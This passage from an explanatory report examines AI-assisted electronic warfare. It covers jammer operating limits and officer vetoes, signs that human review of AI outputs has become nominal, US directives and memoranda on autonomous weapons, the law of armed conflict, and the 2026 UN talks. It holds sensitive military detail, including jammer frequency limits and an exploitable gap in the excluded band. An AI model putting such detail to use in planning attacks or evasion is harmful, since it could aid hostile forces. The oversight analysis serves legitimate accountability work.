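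| Frequency | Transmit from 8.5 to 10 gigahertz, except from 9.3 to 9.5, where merchant ships' radars operate |
| Power | Use a quarter of its maximum power until another sensor detects an approaching object, then full power |
| Area | Transmit only inside the patrol area, and never towards the airport on the northern shore |
| Duration | Jam one emitter for up to 90 seconds, with the whole order expiring at 06:00 |

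The 90 seconds are the slower missile's flight time in the earlier example, so an emitter still transmitting after that is probably not a missile.

Some events return the decision to the officer on watch, who has five seconds to answer. The decoy could come too late if the wait were longer, because the crew had seven seconds to spare against the faster missile in the earlier time budget.

| What returns the decision to the officer | What happens if nobody answers |
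|---|---|
| A possible missile radar is outside one of the limits | The ship launches a decoy and doesn't jam |
| Someone reports interference, and the jammer stops at once | The jammer stays off that band |
| Jamming has lasted 90 seconds | The jammer stops |
| The jammer has started three times in ten minutes, so an opponent may be provoking it | It continues, but uses only techniques the opponent has already seen |
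| The classifier mislabels a friendly radar it usually recognises | Automatic jamming stops, and only the conventional chain can launch decoys |

At 02:14:00 the receiver picks up a signal at 9.7 gigahertz from the south-west. Both chains identify it as one of the named missiles, so the jammer starts at quarter power and alerts the officer. It pauses briefly every second to listen. The officer watches the signal's strength instead of trying to repeat the identification. A missile that started 27 km away at 900 metres a second would be 9 km away after 20 seconds, and its signal would be nine times as strong. At 300 metres a second, it would be 21 km away and its signal would be about 65% stronger.

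After 20 seconds, the signal's strength hasn't changed. The officer stops the jamming at 02:14:25 and keeps a decoy ready in case the signal is misleading. In the morning, analysts find that the signal came from a coastguard vessel, which lost the use of one radar for 25 seconds.

At 03:40 a ship's classifier reports a missile radar at 9.4 gigahertz with 91% confidence. Merchant ships use the same band, so the jammer cannot transmit there without the officer's approval. The officer is answering a radio call and misses the alert. After five seconds without a response, the ship launches a decoy by default. If the signal came from a fishing boat, the ship has wasted a decoy. Jamming by default could have blanked the radars of nearby merchant ships in the dark, and doing nothing would have left the ship without a countermeasure if the missile was real.

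The limits also create a weakness, because an opponent who learns about them could build a missile radar that works at 9.4 gigahertz, where the jammer won't respond automatically. The captain therefore shouldn't rely on the jammer alone, and the group commander should review the excluded band if such a missile appears.

For each event, the ship keeps:

- the recorded pulses from one minute before the alert to one minute after it
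- the versions of the model and threat library, and the limits in force
- both chains' results and what the officer's display showed
- the frequencies, power and times of every transmission
- the officer's answer and how long it took, or the fact that nobody answered
- any stop order, with who sent it, how it arrived, and when jamming resumed

At a million pulses a second and 32 bytes per pulse, two minutes of data take up about 4 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Keeping everything would take more than 100 gigabytes an hour, so the ship also saves just one randomly chosen minute from each hour to help analysts find missed threats.

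### Signs that oversight has become nominal

An approval rate near 100% is a warning, but it can also mean that the system is very good, so it has to be compared with the system's error rate. If tests show that 3% of the system's outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 0.2%, the reviewers are catching at most one error in 15.

Approval times can be more revealing. A 300-word summary takes over a minute to read at normal speed, so if approvals typically take six seconds, most reviewers aren't reading it. Other warning signs are difficult cases that take no longer than easy ones, or 50 approvals in the last few minutes of a shift. The software can also record whether anyone opened the evidence.

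Some reviewers have enough time but can't understand what they are approving. The Cipher Brief reports that Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions, the company hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. An EW reviewer who can't read a pulse recording is in much the same position, however much review time the law requires.

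A veto needs a different test, because it may go unused for months if the system works well. The unit should order a stop without warning during an exercise and time how long the transmission continues. It should also check what happened after earlier rejections. If senior officers overruled all of them, or the same target reappeared in the queue an hour later under a new number, reviewers will learn that rejecting an output only makes more work.

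A minimum reading time may only teach reviewers to wait before they click, so planted errors are a better test of whether they are checking the system's decisions. If reviewers miss most of these errors, the unit can slow the system or narrow its task until they can check its decisions properly. If it does neither, it should record the decisions as automatic, and the commander who set the limits should be accountable for them.

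## What law and military policy require

A captain whose jammer picks its own targets comes under different rules from an officer who approves a strike on a radar whose signal was intercepted, even if the same classifier identified both signals. US weapons policy depends mainly on whether a machine selects and engages a target, while the law of armed conflict depends on whether someone is carrying out an attack and what that person could have checked first. Software that only identifies a signal may fall outside the weapons policy but still determine whom the force attacks.

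### Human judgment and testing in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

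The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each action. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to use the system. The weapon must then complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input. The frigate's written order in the earlier example works in the same way. The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. This might have helped the Patriot director who didn't expect launchers on ready status to fire.

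The testing rules require developers to test the system under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and to analyse unexpected behaviour. They must confirm that they can reprogram its algorithms quickly with new data. If they change the system after its first operational test, they must check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature.

This last rule is hard to apply to a jammer that learns in flight. If every update to its learned values counts as a change, the jammer would need retesting after almost every encounter. If only a new software version counts, it could behave very differently from the version that passed and still not be retested. The directive doesn't define which updates count. A workable reading is that testers approve a range of behaviour, and anything outside it counts as a change.

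The directive requires tests of whether the AI in a weapon is robust, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is wrong to claim that it doesn't cover the use of AI. The article's claim that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI is fair, since "robust" means robust "according to design requirements", and the directive sets no error rate or number of trials. A classifier could therefore pass its tests and still fail at new distances, as the ORACLE networks did, if nobody wrote new distances into its requirements.

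### Why a jammer may avoid senior review

The Pentagon's directive normally requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, and from three before it enters service. It exempts several categories, including supervised systems that defend ships, bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. It also exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", which seems to describe jamming a radar. If so, an adaptive jammer could enter service without the senior review that an autonomous drone built to crash into the same radar would need.

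The exemption removes only the senior review, and the requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review remain. Because the force must also comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, a developer who claims the exemption has to show that the jammer meets that directive.

A weakness of the exemption is that it depends on the target and not on where the harm occurs. A false navigation signal acts only on equipment, even when it sends a missile towards houses. An official deciding whether to exempt a jammer should therefore consider what the jammed object will do next. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so a tool that enters a radio network through its antenna and alters its software may not be subject even to the testing rules.

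### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Nearly two weeks after that deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 text as the department's policy. It is unclear whether a new version has since taken effect, so anyone applying the exemption should check which text is in force.

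The memorandum applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, not only weapons. This AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a better standard for a signal classifier than the directive's, because an opponent will try to create unfamiliar conditions. The memorandum sets no passing threshold, but it required officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days.

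### Speed as official policy

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in January 2026. According to Oliverio, it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around current AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote its call for adoption at "wartime speed" and conclude that the department considers delay worse than moving before it has settled questions of safety and oversight. The strategy supports that reading, since it calls on the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. It also aims to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

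Thirty days is enough to test a system by replaying thousands of recorded signals or planting errors in a set of reports, but it is probably too short for realistic trials with several headquarters. The target mainly affects general-purpose models that summarise intelligence or draft plans, because radar classifiers are not released to the public. The strategy doesn't cancel the directive's testing rules, but an officer who asks for another month of tests now has to argue against a stated preference for speed.

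Delay can be dangerous, but in the earlier example of staged library updates, whether the delay was worth the risk depended on how likely a fault was. Staff who assume that delay is generally worse have less reason to estimate that likelihood.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone equipment on 28 September 2026. It affects EW directly because many counter-drone systems are jammers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. They should complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the equipment in operations.

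Under the memorandum, services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Moving a learned classifier from a desert base to a city airport changes none of its code but could greatly change its error rate, so reviewers should treat a new signal environment as a material change. The memorandum also spares systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. That is reasonable for a sensor that alerts a guard, but if the sensor's label starts a jammer automatically, reviewers should examine the sensor and jammer together. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy, so units should work from that version.

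Suppliers' restrictions may also matter less in the future. The Arms Control Association reports that a Pentagon order requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. If a contract permits any lawful use, the limits have to come from the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

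### A smaller test office

Directive 3000.09 gives much of the independent checking to DOT&E. The office oversees testing standards, approves test plans for major programmes, and judges whether the tests were realistic enough. It also decides what data a programme must collect after a system enters service and which later changes need more testing.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The order left the office's duties under the directive unchanged, so each remaining person has more to review. DOT&E had reported the false alarms of the Army's missile warning system and the inadequate data on the F-15's jamming. With fewer people, it may examine fewer systems or examine each one less closely.

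The effect of the cuts on safety is hard to measure, because a fall in reported faults could mean that equipment has improved or that fewer people are looking. A better measure would be the number of faults crews find in service that a realistic test should have caught, though for EW equipment that number would probably be secret.

Congress may move some testing to a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create the command and give it its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The proposal was only in the Senate's version of the bill. The command would have specialists close to the equipment, which could make tests faster and more relevant. But it would also be judging systems that it wants to use, so an outside office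 should at least see the raw results.

### British and NATO policy

British and NATO policies use similar language but cover AI in defence generally. The UK's Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A related British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for clear human responsibility and appropriate judgment and care.

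The breadth of these policies is useful because they can apply to a tool that only labels intercepts. But "appropriate" still has to be defined in terms a unit can test, such as the share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a force uses. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive violence, so a ship's crew that fires at an approaching aircraft is attacking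 it in the legal sense.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer with an hour to decide on the possibly civil radar at the edge of a town can look for it in civil aviation records or request a new image, and should do so. If a radar whose type is just as uncertain is guiding a missile that will arrive in 30 seconds, those checks aren't feasible. The same confidence score may therefore be enough in one case and not in the other, and the treaty sets no minimum percentage for either.

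Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that comes with the situation from pressure that commanders create. Their example of the first is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Their example of the second is the reported Israeli use of AI to select targets in Gaza, where an anonymous source said the team was judged on how many targets it generated. The distinction matters for the duty to verify because a commander who could have approved fewer targets that day has a weak claim that checking each one wasn't feasible.

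Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice in Gaza failed to meet the duty of precaution. The 20-second reviews are strong evidence for that conclusion if the anonymous accounts are accurate. The researchers also argue that accepting a reported error rate of about 10% breached the rules protecting civilians, because it made some unlawful strikes virtually certain. This argument needs more support. Every way of identifying targets produces some mistakes, and the law doesn't require perfection, so whether accepting that rate was unlawful depends on which further checks were available and how many errors they would have caught.

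AI may also expand the checks that the law requires. If a program can compare a target record with recent satellite images in a minute, that check becomes feasible for nearly every planned strike. A headquarters that has such a program but doesn't use it would struggle to explain why. In the Minab case, images showing the change to the building had existed for years.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

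Additional Protocol I also requires states to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the US buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A lawyer reviewing a jammer needs to know which signals it can affect and how it responds to unknown ones.

The treaty's phrase is broader than "weapon", so it could include targeting software that changes how a force chooses whom to attack. States don't agree on how much it covers. Retraining makes the review harder to apply. If a lawyer approves a classifier in January and engineers retrain it every week, it will have changed about 50 times by December. Reviewing every change in full would be impractical, but the lawyer could specify in the January review which changes would invalidate it, such as a new class of target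 or a higher false alarm rate on civil radars.

### When jamming counts as an attack

The full duty to verify a target applies only to attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Jamming a military radio doesn't usually damage anything, and lawyers have traditionally not regarded it as an attack. But violence can include an act's foreseeable consequences. If a crew disables an airliner's navigation in cloud and expects it to crash, that can be an attack even though no explosive is used.

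The cases in between are disputed. On one view, an operation is an attack only if it causes physical damage, injury or death. A broader view also includes disabling an object without damaging it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this view on computer networks. Even the broader view may not cover jamming a radar that works again as soon as the jamming stops. A false signal that makes a drone crash into an empty field looks like an attack because it destroys the drone, although the same transmitter at lower power might only have made the drone turn back.

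Jamming that doesn't count as an attack still has legal limits. The protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and medical services have special protection. A commander who knows that ambulances use a frequency can't ignore them on the grounds that jamming is non-violent. The commander can avoid most of the dispute over whether jamming is an attack by asking whether people could foreseeably die if the signal is lost or falsified. If they could, the staff should verify the target as they would for a missile.

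### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding.

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.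 The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

An agreement in 2028 might still leave out most of EW. The UN's *Final report* (2025) describes the experts' subject as "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but a jammer is not normally lethal, and decision-support software leaves the formal decision to a person. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so what counts as one could change. A drone that finds radars by their signals and attacks them without human approval would almost certainly be covered.

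### Software that only identifies a signal

The table follows one classifier through five products. It assumes that the 2023 directive is in force.

| What the classifier's label does | Directive's rules on judgment and testing | Approval by senior officials | Likely scope of the UN talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a drone to attack a radar without approval | Apply | Needed, unless an exemption fits | Inside |
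| Fires a ship's defensive missile while an operator supervises | Apply | Not needed for defence against sudden or massed attacks by equipment | Disputed |
| Starts a jammer that chooses its own targets | Apply if the jammer is a weapon system | Probably not needed | Outside |
| Puts a radar on a target list for an officer | Apply only if the software is part of a weapon system | Not needed | Outside |
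| Adds a symbol to an intelligence map | Probably don't apply | Not needed | Outside |

The fourth product can cause the same deaths as the first. If the classifier mistakes a civil radar for a missile radar, the drone attacks the wrong place at once. The target list leads to the same mistake an hour later if the officer sees only a name and coordinates. The proposed five-second minimum wouldn't help, because it starts only after the classifier has misidentified the radar.

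*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend human control to decision-support systems through better design, clear responsibility and training. They prefer a treaty but would accept national doctrine and military manuals. After the result in Geneva, the manuals are the more realistic route for the next two years.

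There are good reasons not to extend the whole directive. Almost any information can influence a strike, including a weather forecast, and a rule that treats all of it as a weapon would be impossible to apply. Senior review could also hold up urgent updates. If three officials took a week to approve a threat library that programmers had written in three hours, crews would fly with the old library in the meantime. The law already makes commanders responsible for verifying targets, whatever software they use. Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul.

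These objections are strong against senior review but much weaker against testing. Testing a classifier on civil radars, showing its uncertainty to the next user and keeping the original recording wouldn't require three senior officials. The air force's risk matrix for library updates already lets a commander accept a known risk without waiting for approval from Washington. The Pentagon could apply these duties whenever a label can lead to the use of force without anyone examining the signal again. The rule wouldn't cover a map symbol that an analyst will check against the recording until software copied that symbol to a target list.
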